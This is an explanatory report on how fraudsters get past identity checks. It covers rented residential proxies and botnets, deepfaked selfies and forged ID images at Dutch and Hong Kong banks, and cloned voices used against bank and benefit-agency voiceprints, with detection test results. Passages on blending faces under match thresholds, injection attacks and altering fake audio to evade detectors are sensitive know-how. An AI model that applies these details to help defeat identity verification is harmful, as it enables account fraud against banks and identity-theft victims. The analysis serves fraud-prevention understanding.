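Websites are reluctant to block home IP addresses because they would lose real customers, and this makes those addresses worth renting. A residential proxy is a service that sends a customer's traffic through someone else's home connection. The customer's request goes to the proxy company's server, which passes it to a device in that home, such as a phone or a television. The device contacts the website and sends the reply back the same way.

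Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* lists lawful uses for proxies, including price comparison and app testing. They are also cheap. According to Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, the large service NetNut opened in 2017 with prices from $3.50 to $15 per gigabyte. Assuming a sign-up uses five megabytes, the address costs between two and eight cents at those prices. An American text-message code costs 26 cents, so the address adds little to c, the price of an attempt.

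### 911 S5 and the unemployment claims

The largest documented losses come from 911 S5. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes an indictment against YunHe Wang, a Chinese national arrested in May 2024. The indictment alleges that between 2014 and July 2022 he and others infected millions of home Windows computers and rented out their internet connections. The malicious code came with pirated software and with VPN programs, which people install to hide their IP addresses. Over the years, the infected computers had more than 19 million IP addresses.

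The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came through these addresses during the pandemic, with a confirmed loss of more than $5.9 billion, or about $10,500 per claim. Wang allegedly earned about $99 million from the service between 2018 and 2022, less than 2% of that loss. The Justice Department notes that the indictment is only an allegation.

A home IP address made a claim from abroad look local, but to be paid, the claim also needed personal details that the benefits office accepted. Limiting the number of claims per address might not have helped much. The network had 613,841 US addresses over its life, more than one for each fraudulent claim, although not all were available at the same time.

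Investigators seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers almost two years after 911 S5 shut down. Some of these belonged to an attempt to rebuild it under another name.

### IPIDEA, SocksEscort and NetNut

The computers in 911 S5 were infected with malware. IPIDEA, a Chinese-run network that Google disrupted in January 2026, got many of its devices through ordinary-looking apps. Its operators offered app developers ready-made code, called a software development kit, to build into their apps, and usually paid them per download, SecurityWeek reports. Once someone installed the app, their phone or computer began relaying strangers' traffic, typically without the knowledge of whoever owned the internet connection.

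Google found the code in more than 600 Android apps. Babu reports in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* that 3,075 Windows files were also connected to the network's control servers, and that the operation took at least 13 proxy brands offline. In one week that January, Google had seen more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

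Some people join such networks knowingly, because an app promises to pay them for spare bandwidth. A website can't tell their connections from those of people who never agreed. A device that relays traffic can also put the rest of the home at risk. Criminals used IPIDEA connections to get behind people's routers and infect other devices on their home networks, which they built into a very large attack network called Kimwolf.

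In March 2026, European and US authorities acted against a smaller service, SocksEscort, which infected routers directly. According to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026), the service's website offered addresses in 102 countries to about 124,000 customers. They paid more than €5 million, or roughly €40 each. The authorities took down 24 servers and seized 34 domains.

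Eurojust says the service had compromised 369,000 routers and other devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands* gives 369,000 as the number of IP addresses offered since 2020, and says only about 8,000 routers were for sale in February 2026. The Justice Department's description is more plausible, since one router can have many addresses over six years. Even 8,000 routers were enough for serious fraud. A cryptocurrency customer lost $1 million and a Pennsylvania manufacturer lost $700,000. People who bought access to the service also used it to make false unemployment claims.

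NetNut, another of these networks, is owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Security companies had found that NetNut relied on at least two million devices, such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, whose owners had given little or no consent. Before the seizure, Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet (a network of hijacked devices).

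Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that 316 groups of attackers used suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June. Cassar warns against using this figure and IPIDEA's 550 to rank the two networks, because Google may have counted the groups differently.

Google removed NetNut's code from Android devices that run its built-in security software. But Krebs on Security explains that many cheap streaming boxes use unofficial versions of Android without that software, and some come with proxy code already installed. Owners would have to replace these boxes, but most have no reason to suspect a problem.

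### What the takedowns removed

NetNut gained many customers after Google disrupted IPIDEA. IPIDEA kept operating by reselling other companies' connections. Google says operators that lose their own devices commonly buy capacity from competitors.

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* tried to measure how much of the network remained after the seizure. The company had been recording about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour, and within three days of the seizure that number fell by more than 99%. Over the next two weeks, it searched other proxy networks for the 33 million addresses it had seen on NetNut in the final 30 days. Because home IP addresses get reassigned anyway, it ran the same test for comparison from a date in June, when NetNut was still working.

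| Last seen on NetNut | Found on other networks, June comparison | Found on other networks, after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days before | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days before | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days before | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days before | 37.1% | 35.2% |

The takedown had a small effect. Layer3 Intel estimates that it removed about 1.06 million addresses beyond normal turnover, or 3% of those the company had seen in the last month. Comparing with June is a sensible way to separate the takedown's effect from normal turnover. But hundreds of homes may share an address, so an address that appears on two networks isn't necessarily the same device, and the networks could overlap less than they seem to. Layer3 Intel also has a commercial interest in proxy tracking.

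IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* counted nearly 79 million addresses on six proxy services in 90 days, and 46% of them appeared on more than one service. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* concludes that new services quickly met the demand that IPIDEA had served. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, June 2026) reports an estimate by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a US campaign group, that proxy services were using 20 million American connections.

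The takedowns put particular operators out of business, at least for a while, and the NetNut seizure also disrupted the hijacked devices behind NetNut's network. They changed much less for websites trying to stop fake sign-ups, because c barely changes if one supplier closes and its customers can rent many of the same connections elsewhere.

### What AI adds

None of these services needed AI, because the addresses they rent out are real and don't have to be faked. So far, AI has mainly increased demand for them. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, explains that AI developers want large amounts of web data, but many sites have restricted automated copying. Companies that collect the data have therefore turned to home connections to hide their activity. Proxy networks have grown and become more profitable, and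 criminals can hide in the extra traffic. IPinfo also names demand for AI data as a driver, but neither source measures how much of the growth it explains.

AI can also make more fake accounts worth running, as it does with rented phone numbers. An operator with a thousand AI-run accounts needs them to appear to come from many different homes, which is affordable at a few cents per sign-up.

A person's own AI agent is a harder case because nobody has done anything wrong. If the agent runs on a laptop in Lyon, its traffic comes from the family's real address, with the correct location and connection type and no history of abuse. The website can't tell whether a member of the family is at the keyboard. If the same agent runs in a data centre, the site may treat an honest customer as a bot. Some human visitors already have this problem. Hsu and colleagues found that cloud companies account for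 12% of the traffic from massively shared IPv4 addresses, much of it from proxy services, including one that businesses use to protect their staff's browsing. A site that needs to tell customers from their agents therefore needs the agents to identify themselves.

IP addresses still provide some evidence when fraudsters can rent home connections, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90% of honest sign-ups come from home addresses and 10% from data centres, while for fake sign-ups the proportions are reversed. An honest sign-up is then nine times as likely as a fake one to come from a home address, and a fake sign-up is nine times as likely as an honest one to come from a data centre. Now suppose fraudsters rent proxies until 80% of fake sign-ups also come from home addresses. An honest sign-up is then only about 1.1 times as likely as a fake one to come from a home address,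 so a home address is almost no evidence that a sign-up is honest. A fake sign-up is still twice as likely as an honest one to come from a data centre, because some fraudsters don't bother to pay for a proxy.

An IP address is therefore a weak signal, useful if a site combines it with other, independent signals. IST reports that fraudsters can rent connections in a chosen ZIP code or even neighbourhood to get past location checks when they open bank accounts. If a fraudster has picked a connection near the address on a stolen identity, the bank learns nothing new from the match.

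Criminals in Ghana and the United States used 911 S5's home IP addresses and stolen credit cards to place about 2,525 orders, worth $5.5 million, with an online shop for the US military. The IP addresses hid where the orders came from, but card-fraud software and investigators still stopped most of the orders. The actual loss was about $254,000, less than 5% of the orders' value.

Cloudflare scores each request on many features, and Giotsas and Fayed found that its bot detection doesn't penalise people for sharing an address. According to Layer3 Intel, Google's search engine has begun showing puzzles to visitors from known proxy addresses, but only when the browser is new and has no cookies or history. This spares most people whose homes are part of a proxy network, though a family with an infected streaming box may still get an unexplained puzzle when they set up a new laptop.

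## Identity cards and selfies: 46 accounts at a Dutch bank

Unlike a phone number or a home IP address, an identity document and the selfie that goes with it reach a bank only as pictures, which an attacker can forge. In 2025 a man in Amsterdam used other people's documents and altered selfies to open dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands.

### The remote check, step by step

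At a branch, a clerk can tilt a passport, feel the paper and compare the photo with the person at the counter. ABN AMRO began letting new customers skip that visit years ago. Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie* describes how they could join by sending a photo of their passport or identity card, a selfie and a one-cent online payment. The payment relied on an earlier identity check, because it came from an account at a bank that should already have checked its holder. Customers who have to prove their identity again now log in, scan their document and take a selfie, according to ABN AMRO's *Providing your ID*.

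Some banks do much more with the two pictures than others. In a thorough check, software first reads the name, date of birth, number and expiry date on the document, which is enough to reject an expired passport or one that doesn't match the application form. It then compares the fonts, spacing and colours with a template for that type of document, and checks that the lines of code at the bottom of a passport page agree with the printed details. This catches careless forgeries, but much of a passport's protection comes from features like holograms and raised print, and most of that is lost in a flat photo.

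Where the state allows it, the bank can also look the document up in a register. It sends the name, number and date of birth, and usually gets back a yes, a no, or a warning that the owner has reported the document lost. This check rejects invented numbers, but it accepts a copy of a valid passport no matter who sends it.

The face match is supposed to catch that person. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. If the distance is below a set limit, it treats the faces as one person's. The limit has to be fairly high, because a passport photo can be nearly ten years old and its owner may have grown a beard since.

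A fraudster can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and his face is 1.0 away from the photo on a stolen card, so his own selfie fails. If he blends the two faces and the result lies halfway between them, it is about 0.5 from each and passes. These numbers are invented and real blends don't land exactly halfway, but one picture can be close enough to two people to match both.

A liveness check happens during the selfie. In some versions, the user has to turn their head or follow a dot, while others only analyse the video. A printed photo of the passport's owner should fail. The check doesn't identify the person, so it is only useful together with the face match.

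### How the Amsterdam fraud worked

The man started with genuine identity documents. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, some came from social media and others from people who answered an advert for an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a classified-ads site. The advertiser asked anyone interested for a copy of their identity document. Landlords often ask for this, so few would have found it strange.

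Copies of identity documents are easy to get in other ways too. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 people in which 47% of young adults and 35% of people aged 35 and over kept a copy of their identity document online, for example in their email. Anyone who breaks into one of those mailboxes gets the copy.

The bank's system asked each applicant for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Amsterdams Dagblad's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026) reports that the man sent doctored pictures of his own face, which the system accepted as matching the documents. He did this for months. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) adds that uses of the accounts included bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff and persuade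 people to move their savings.

Then he mistakenly submitted one application with a woman's identity document and a selfie of a man. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a case study by Brightside, which sells staff training, says a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the software had missed it. ABN AMRO investigated and found the other accounts.

iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, gives more detail about the arrest. Border police stopped the man and found envelopes with debit cards and PINs, dozens of fake identity documents, and conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security. Brightside points out that he used the chatbot only for research and made the faces with other software.

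In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and created the images. But several of the photos and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. When the court asked how the original photos had got onto his phone, he said it was maybe through links on Telegram.

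Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank. In March 2026 the court ordered more investigation instead of giving a verdict, according to iProov. On 17 June it convicted the man and imposed the prison sentence prosecutors had requested. Reports of the verdict, such as Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), put the number of accounts at 47, one more than at the earlier hearing. The compensation rose to more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

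He may not have worked alone. On 28 October, police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money. He has not been convicted, but a court has extended his detention by thirty days. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* doesn't name the bank, but reports that a co-suspect was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which suggests the bank is ABN AMRO. If it is the same case, ABN AMRO went to the police in May 2025.

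The new part of this fraud was the software that blends faces. A thief who looked nothing like a passport's owner used to be able to do little with it online, because he would fail the face match. Blending the faces let this thief use the documents of dozens of strangers. In the cost model, AI raised s, the chance that an attempt works, for every stolen document he had. The rest of the scheme was old-fashioned, as he needed a fake advert and had to get hold of the debit cards that the bank sent out by post.

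Those older parts also gave the bank chances to catch him. If several new customers had their cards sent to one address, a simple search would show it. The bank could also have compared the selfies, which were supposed to show different people but all contained some of his face. It is uncertain whether software would have recognised him in 46 different blends, and comparing every new customer with all existing ones intrudes on their privacy. But an ordinary face match only checks whether one selfie fits one document. It doesn't check whether the same person has already applied under another name, as happens in a Sybil attack.

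Dividing the compensation by 47 gives about €280 per account, which is not much for a large bank. That figure may leave out the cost of the investigation, and it certainly leaves out what helpdesk fraudsters took from their victims. As with phone operators and SIM farms, the organisation best placed to stop the fraud may lose much less from it than other people do.

About a year before ABN AMRO found its 46 accounts, the Dutch government knew of the danger, but it seemed far away. In April 2024 a member of parliament asked the finance minister about a report that criminals were copying people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied in May, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024), that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank.

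### Lost identity cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police announced eight arrests in a similar case in April 2025. The suspects had allegedly used at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost to apply for 44 bank accounts. Thirty of the applications (68%) succeeded. The South China Morning Post reports that the group laundered more than HK$1 million (about US$129,000) through the accounts.

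The Hong Kong group seems to have changed the picture of the document to fit the selfie, rather than changing the selfie to fit the document as the Amsterdam man did. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Chief Inspector Sun Yi-ki said the group first merged a scammer's features with the cardholder's appearance and then uploaded the scammer's selfie. News coverage often treats the two methods as the same, and iProov calls them the same technique.

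iProov argues that better liveness checks would have stopped the Amsterdam fraud. In Hong Kong, if Sun's description is right, even a perfect liveness check could have let the scammer in, because he was a live person showing his own face and the forgery was in the picture of the identity card.

Checking for lost cards would have been much simpler than verifying faces, and it might have worked. If the owners reported their cards lost before the scammers used them, a bank with access to a list of lost cards would have had a reason to refuse every application. Experts told the South China Morning Post that banks couldn't verify personal data during the application and so had to rely on photos. One of them, Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, said that banks have "no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces".

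The same list would have been useless in Amsterdam, because the people who applied for the flat had sent copies of their passports and still had the originals, so they had nothing to report. People usually notice when a card is stolen, but they may not find out that a fraudster has copied one until the police or a debt collector calls.

In October 2025 Hong Kong police arrested another 22 people. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reports that this group also used lost cards and AI, and that 19 of its 23 applications to seven banks and payment services succeeded. The group was active until April 2025, so some of these applications may be ones police had already announced, and adding the two sets together could count them twice.

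Both success rates also come from groups that the police caught. The police might never notice a group whose applications all failed, and a very successful one may still be operating. So 68% and 83% show that some banks had weak checks, but they aren't estimates of how often deepfake applications succeed in general.

In an earlier Hong Kong case, a group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people and ran a face-swap program during the face check. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group opened 54 accounts. It also made up to 90 loan applications, but lenders granted only four, worth HK$200,000 in total. Lenders also refuse loans for other reasons, so the refusals can't all be attributed to the face check. Still, the group had far less success getting loans, which put the lenders' own money at risk, than opening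 accounts.

A fraudster can use one identity card at many banks, much as a SIM farm reuses one phone number, and each bank may see the card only once.

Criminals also used real identities. In the October case, police said more than HK$190 million went through 18 "stooge" accounts, and those arrested included 15 stooge account holders, according to the South China Morning Post. A stooge lets criminals use an account in the stooge's own name, a form of renting that none of the checks described so far would catch.

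### Documents that no state ever issued

In both cities the fraudsters started with a card or passport that a government had issued to a real person. Others buy a picture of a document that never existed. The best-known seller was the website OnlyFake, which Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, ran from 2021 into 2024. In February 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. The office described the case as among the first over digital fakes.

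OnlyFake's customers entered a photo and personal details, and the site produced an image of the finished document. It offered driver's licences for all 50 US states, US passports and passports of 56 other countries (Washington Times, 2026). It sold only images, not physical counterfeits (Biometric Update). An image would be useless at a border, but a bank that accepts uploads needs nothing more. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in revenue.

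Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* puts his early price at $15 per document. At that price, $1.2 million would buy 80,000 documents, but prosecutors cite more than 10,000, so either he later charged much more or the true number is much higher. He also claimed that neural networks made the images, but that was a seller's boast, and good templates and ordinary software could also have produced convincing pictures.

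A register lookup works well against a document with an invented name and number. It is much weaker against a fake that combines a real person's details with the fraudster's photo. The register confirms that a person with that name, number and date of birth exists. The selfie matches the photo on the document because both show the fraudster, who is a live person and so passes the liveness check without a deepfake. The register returns no photo, so nobody compares the fraudster's face with anything the state holds.

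The table shows which checks can stop which frauds, assuming the fraudster fakes only the picture named at the top of the column.

| Check | Invented document | Real document, altered selfie (Amsterdam) | Real card, altered photo (Hong Kong) | Owner rents out their identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout test | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Register lookup, no photo | Only if the details are invented too | No | Only if the register lists the card as lost | No |
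| Face match with the document | No | Only if the blend is poor | Only if the blend is poor | No |
| Liveness check | No | Yes, if it detects the alteration | No | No |
| Face match with the register's own photo | Yes | Only if the blend is poor | Yes | No |

A photo from the register helps most, but it would not have stopped the fraud at ABN AMRO, because the documents there already carried the right photos and the man had made his selfies to match them. To stop both frauds, a bank has to compare the selfie with a photo that the applicant couldn't alter, and also establish that the selfie is real.

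### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

One of the two main ways to get past a liveness check is a presentation attack, in which the fraudster shows a real camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on a screen. The camera records what is in front of it, so the defender can look for traces of the fake, such as the edge of the paper, the fine grid of a screen, or a face with no depth.

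In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds prepared images into the checking software as if the camera had just taken them. Software that is very good at spotting masks may miss the attack completely, because there is no mask, paper or screen to find. The bank needs evidence that a real camera has just taken the images. Its app can check the phone for signs of tampering, and its server can ask for something unpredictable, such as a particular movement, that a video recorded earlier won't contain, although a deepfake generated live can follow some instructions too.

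Injection is also easier to repeat, because a program can send images all day, while a mask takes time to make and somebody has to wear it.

iProov concedes that it is not publicly known whether the Amsterdam selfies were presented, uploaded or injected, but still concludes that a check like its own would have flagged them. That may be right, but it's hard to be confident without knowing which method the man used. Under European Banking Authority guidelines in force since October 2023, banks were already supposed to use liveness checks when they take on customers remotely with no member of staff involved. So either ABN AMRO's process had no liveness check at that point, or it had one and the man got past it.

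Most figures on the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. iProov reports that injection attacks on iPhones and iPads rose by 1,151% in a year. A rise from two attacks to 25 would be about the same percentage, so the figure means little without the starting number. Brightside, also a vendor, advises treating such statistics only as a sign of which way the trend is going.

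Some evidence comes from people who don't sell detection. Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC* reports that a security specialist from TD Bank demonstrated at a 2026 conference how cheap AI tools and webcam plug-ins can defeat live identity checks. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that fraudsters can use swapped faces to open accounts and take out loans. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not how many criminals can carry it out against a particular bank.

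### Whether detection keeps pace

People usually reply that defenders have AI too, and that detection will improve along with the fakes. Independent tests partly support this.

Face matching has become very accurate. In NIST's long-running tests, the best programs wrongly reject fewer than one in a hundred pairs of good photos of the same person. At the same setting, they mistake two strangers for one person about once in a million comparisons. But that second figure comes from strangers who weren't trying to look alike, so it doesn't apply to the Amsterdam man, who designed his pictures to pass.

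NIST has also tested software for detecting presentation attacks. In 2023 it published results for 82 programs from 45 developers, tested against nine kinds of attack. Some programs reliably caught two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. The test covered software that examines ordinary photos and video, not systems that use special cameras or unpredictable challenges, and it did not include injection attacks.

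The most relevant results are about morphs, photos that blend two people's faces so that both people can match the photo. NIST's guidance on morphs, published in August 2025, is mainly for passport offices and border control, but the Hong Kong group was altering card photos in much the same way. A detector trained on images from the same morphing program could catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. If the morphs came from a program it had not been trained on, the detection rate could drop well below 40%.

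Detection therefore keeps pace with known tools, but it lags for a period after a new one appears, and a fraudster can choose when to switch. The Amsterdam fraud lasted for months and ended because a man's face appeared with a woman's identity document, a mismatch that did not require advanced detection to notice.

NIST found steadier results, between 72% and 90%, when the software could compare the suspect photo with a photo known to be genuine. Most banks don't have such a photo of a new customer, but they could get one from a register that shares photos or from the chip in a passport.

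Even a good detector gives a bank a lot of work. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account and 100 of them are frauds. A detector that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 frauds and 999 honest people. Only about one flag in twelve is right, so the bank can't refuse everyone who is flagged, and its staff have to check 1,089 cases. Ten frauds get in anyway. If the fraudsters move to a new tool and the detector catches only 40% of them, 60 get in, and the bank may not notice because the number of flags falls only from 1,089 to 1,039.

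The prices also favour the attacker. At $15 per document and the 68% success rate from Hong Kong, each account opened costs about $22 in documents. Ignoring other expenses, if an account were worth $300 to a criminal (an invented figure), buying documents would be profitable unless detection stopped at least 95% of attempts. Detection doesn't have to make the fraud unprofitable by itself, because the criminal also needs a phone number, a delivery address for the card and someone to move the money. Those costs probably deter more people than the price of the document.

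### What regulators tell banks to look for

In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes. Banks had been reporting more deepfakes since 2023, and many of the reports involved fake identity documents. Only some of the warning signs FinCEN listed concern the picture itself, such as a face that looks much too old or young for the stated date of birth.

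Other signs come from outside the picture. A customer may use a webcam plug-in during a live check, or complain of technical trouble and ask to switch to another way of communicating. The location of their device may not match their documents. A new account may suddenly make many quick payments. Unlike odd pixels, these signs don't disappear as the fakes get better. But residential proxies can supply a matching location for a few cents, and plenty of honest customers have bad webcams.

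According to iProov, NIST's 2025 guidelines make detection of injection attacks mandatory at the higher levels of assurance, and a European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, now sets out how to test that detection. This should help, because until recently a bank could buy a product that had passed a test with masks and photos and assume it was also safe from injected video. The NIST rules are written for US federal agencies, so a bank in Amsterdam or Hong Kong can ignore them unless its own regulator asks for something similar.

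None of these rules requires a bank to decide everything on the day an account opens, so it can start new customers with low limits and raise them as the account builds up a normal history. Lenders in Hong Kong were similarly slower to approve a loan than an account. A fraudster could use an AI agent to make an account look ordinary for months at little cost, but each month delays the payoff and gives the real owner of the document more time to notice. Watching how money moves also gives the bank its best chance of finding stooges, because their papers and faces are genuine.

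## Voice recognition on bank and benefit phone lines

When an account holder phones the bank to check a balance or move money, the bank has no document or selfie to look at. Some banks and public agencies recognise the caller's voice instead. This worked fairly well for years because people who are good at impressions rarely fool the software, but voices cloned by AI are much harder for it to detect.

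### How a voiceprint works

A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes how Voice ID, a product from Amazon's cloud business, made voiceprints. On a customer's first call, staff confirmed who it was in the usual way, perhaps by asking for their mother's maiden name or a texted code. The software then collected 30 seconds of speech, turned features such as rhythm, pitch and loudness into numbers, and stored them as a voiceprint. On later calls it needed ten seconds of speech to make a new voiceprint and compare it with the stored one.

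The bank creates the voiceprint itself, but it still relies on the older checks when a customer enrols. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's phone number and knows the maiden name could enrol his own voice without using AI. The software would then accept his voice and reject the real customer's.

Some systems ask every caller for the same phrase. Callers to Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, say "In Australia, my voice identifies me", according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. Someone else could play a recording of the customer saying that phrase, so other systems listen to ordinary conversation or ask for random words.

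Two recordings of the same person never match exactly, because colds change people's voices and phone lines add noise. The software scores how closely they match, and the bank chooses the lowest score it will accept. In Amazon's product, this threshold could be set anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers.

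About 1% of customers can't get through a typical voice recognition system, according to iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*. The table applies that rate to the 56,000 calls that used voice checks each working day in 2021–22 at Services Australia, which runs Centrelink. The table's other rates are invented.

| Threshold | Customers refused | Refused calls per day | Strangers accepted | Cloned voices accepted |
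|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 560 | 1% | 85% |
| 75 | 4% | 2,240 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 90 | 20% | 11,200 | 0.01% | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 75 keeps out nine in ten of the strangers who used to get in, but it also leads to 1,680 more refused calls a day. It does little to stop voice clones, because a good clone scores nearly as high as the customer. At a threshold of 90, the agency turns away one in five customers and still accepts 40% of the clones. To stop clones, the agency needs a separate program that can tell synthetic speech from a human voice.

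### Two reporters clone themselves

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain by phone using a computer-generated copy of his own voice, as he describes in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the copy by uploading about five minutes of recorded speech to a free cloning service. The bank's automated line asked for his date of birth, which he typed in, and then for the phrase "my voice is my password", which he played in the cloned voice. The first several attempts failed. After he adjusted the clone to sound more natural, the line let him in, and he could see his balances and recent transfers.

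Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, safer than traditional security questions, and only one layer of the bank's protection. The bank said it was adding countermeasures against synthetic voices but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. It also credited Voice ID with a significant fall in phone-banking fraud.

A Guardian Australia reporter then got into his own Centrelink account with a clone of his voice made from four minutes of audio. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* notes that he also needed his customer reference number, which isn't public but appears on Centrelink's letters. By then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office (ATO) customers had used voiceprints. Services Australia continued to say that its system could detect someone impersonating a customer or playing a recording.

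Nuance, the Microsoft-owned company that supplied the software, pointed to a blog post claiming that it detected 86 to 99% of synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If callers can try again and each attempt is independent, a cloned voice has about a 6% chance of getting past software that detects 99% of clones at least once in six tries, and about a 60% chance if the software detects 86%.

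Both reporters had some advantages over a thief, since they knew their own details and could record as much clean speech as they liked. A thief might have to work from whatever the victim has posted online, and a bank could block the account after a few failed calls. But another reporter, for the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, used a clone made from a radio interview. A thief may therefore not need the victim's help if the victim speaks in public.

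In the cost model, cloning mainly raised s, the chance that an attempt works, from near zero. It also kept c low, since Cox paid nothing for his clone. An attacker still needs a separate recording and set of personal details for each victim, so the method suits someone who wants to empty particular accounts.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Most public research on detecting synthetic speech builds on ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. The organisers release genuine and synthetic recordings, and teams compete to tell them apart. Teams often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a program is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real voices. In the 2021 round, the best equal error rate was about 1.3% on speech sent through phone networks and about 15.6% on a broader collection with compressed audio and many speech generators that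 were not in the training data. Detectors of blended passport photos also do worse on images made with unfamiliar software.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested what happens when an attacker tries to fool the detector. They took 474 good-quality fake recordings of 48 people from the 2019 competition and played them to 14 detectors and several voice-matching programs, including Amazon's.

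The matching programs accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of the fakes. The detectors accepted only about 2% to 4%, so they provided almost all the protection. Kassis and Hengartner then altered the recordings to remove signs the detectors relied on, such as the unnaturally empty silences between words. After these changes, the best detector accepted 11.6% of the fakes and the worst accepted 65.8%. The altered voices still matched the victims' well enough to get past most of the matching programs.

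The researchers also estimated the chance of beating a complete system that combined a voice-matching program, a fake-speech detector, and software to check that the caller had said the right words. With six attempts, the chance ranged from about 10% to 99%, depending on the combination. Asking for random words did not help much, because a cloned voice can say anything and the attack took about four seconds.

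Those six-attempt figures assume that each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. If a victim's voice clone is poor, it may fail all six times, so the true rates could be lower.

One way a phone line makes detection harder is that it usually carries less high-frequency sound than an app does, so some of the evidence is lost. Even unaltered fakes sent by phone got past seven of the detectors between 8% and 14% of the time. An eighth, designed for phone audio, accepted only 1.5% of them. The poor line also degraded the altered fakes, but they got past the seven detectors 22% to 57% of the time and past the eighth 6% of the time.

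The bank also cannot control the caller's microphone, because a call can come from any device, including a computer that plays sound straight into the line.

Amazon's matching program accepted 65% of the altered fakes when Kassis and Hengartner tested it without a detector. University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* gives lower success rates for attacks on Amazon's system, 10% for a single four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. These presumably reflect a system with a detector. Amazon added its own detector after hearing about the research, but AWS's instructions show that it worked only if the customer switched on a separate fraud-detection feature. Call centres that used Amazon's Voice ID only to recognise callers got no warning about synthetic speech.

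*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) describes another attack on systems that combine voice matching with a detector, which also requires no knowledge of how the target works. The Waterloo fakes came from 2019 speech generators. Today's clones are much better, so even unaltered ones may now be harder to detect than the Waterloo results suggest.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft pull back

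In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified to hear that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top official for bank supervision, replied that they might be able to work together on new ways to verify people.

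"Fully" goes further than the Waterloo results, in which the best combinations stopped most attacks. But a bank can't be comfortable with a check that one attacker in ten gets past. OpenAI was in a position to know how good voice clones were, because it had built a voice-cloning tool. It had already advised businesses in April 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication, and sixteen months later it still had not released the tool.

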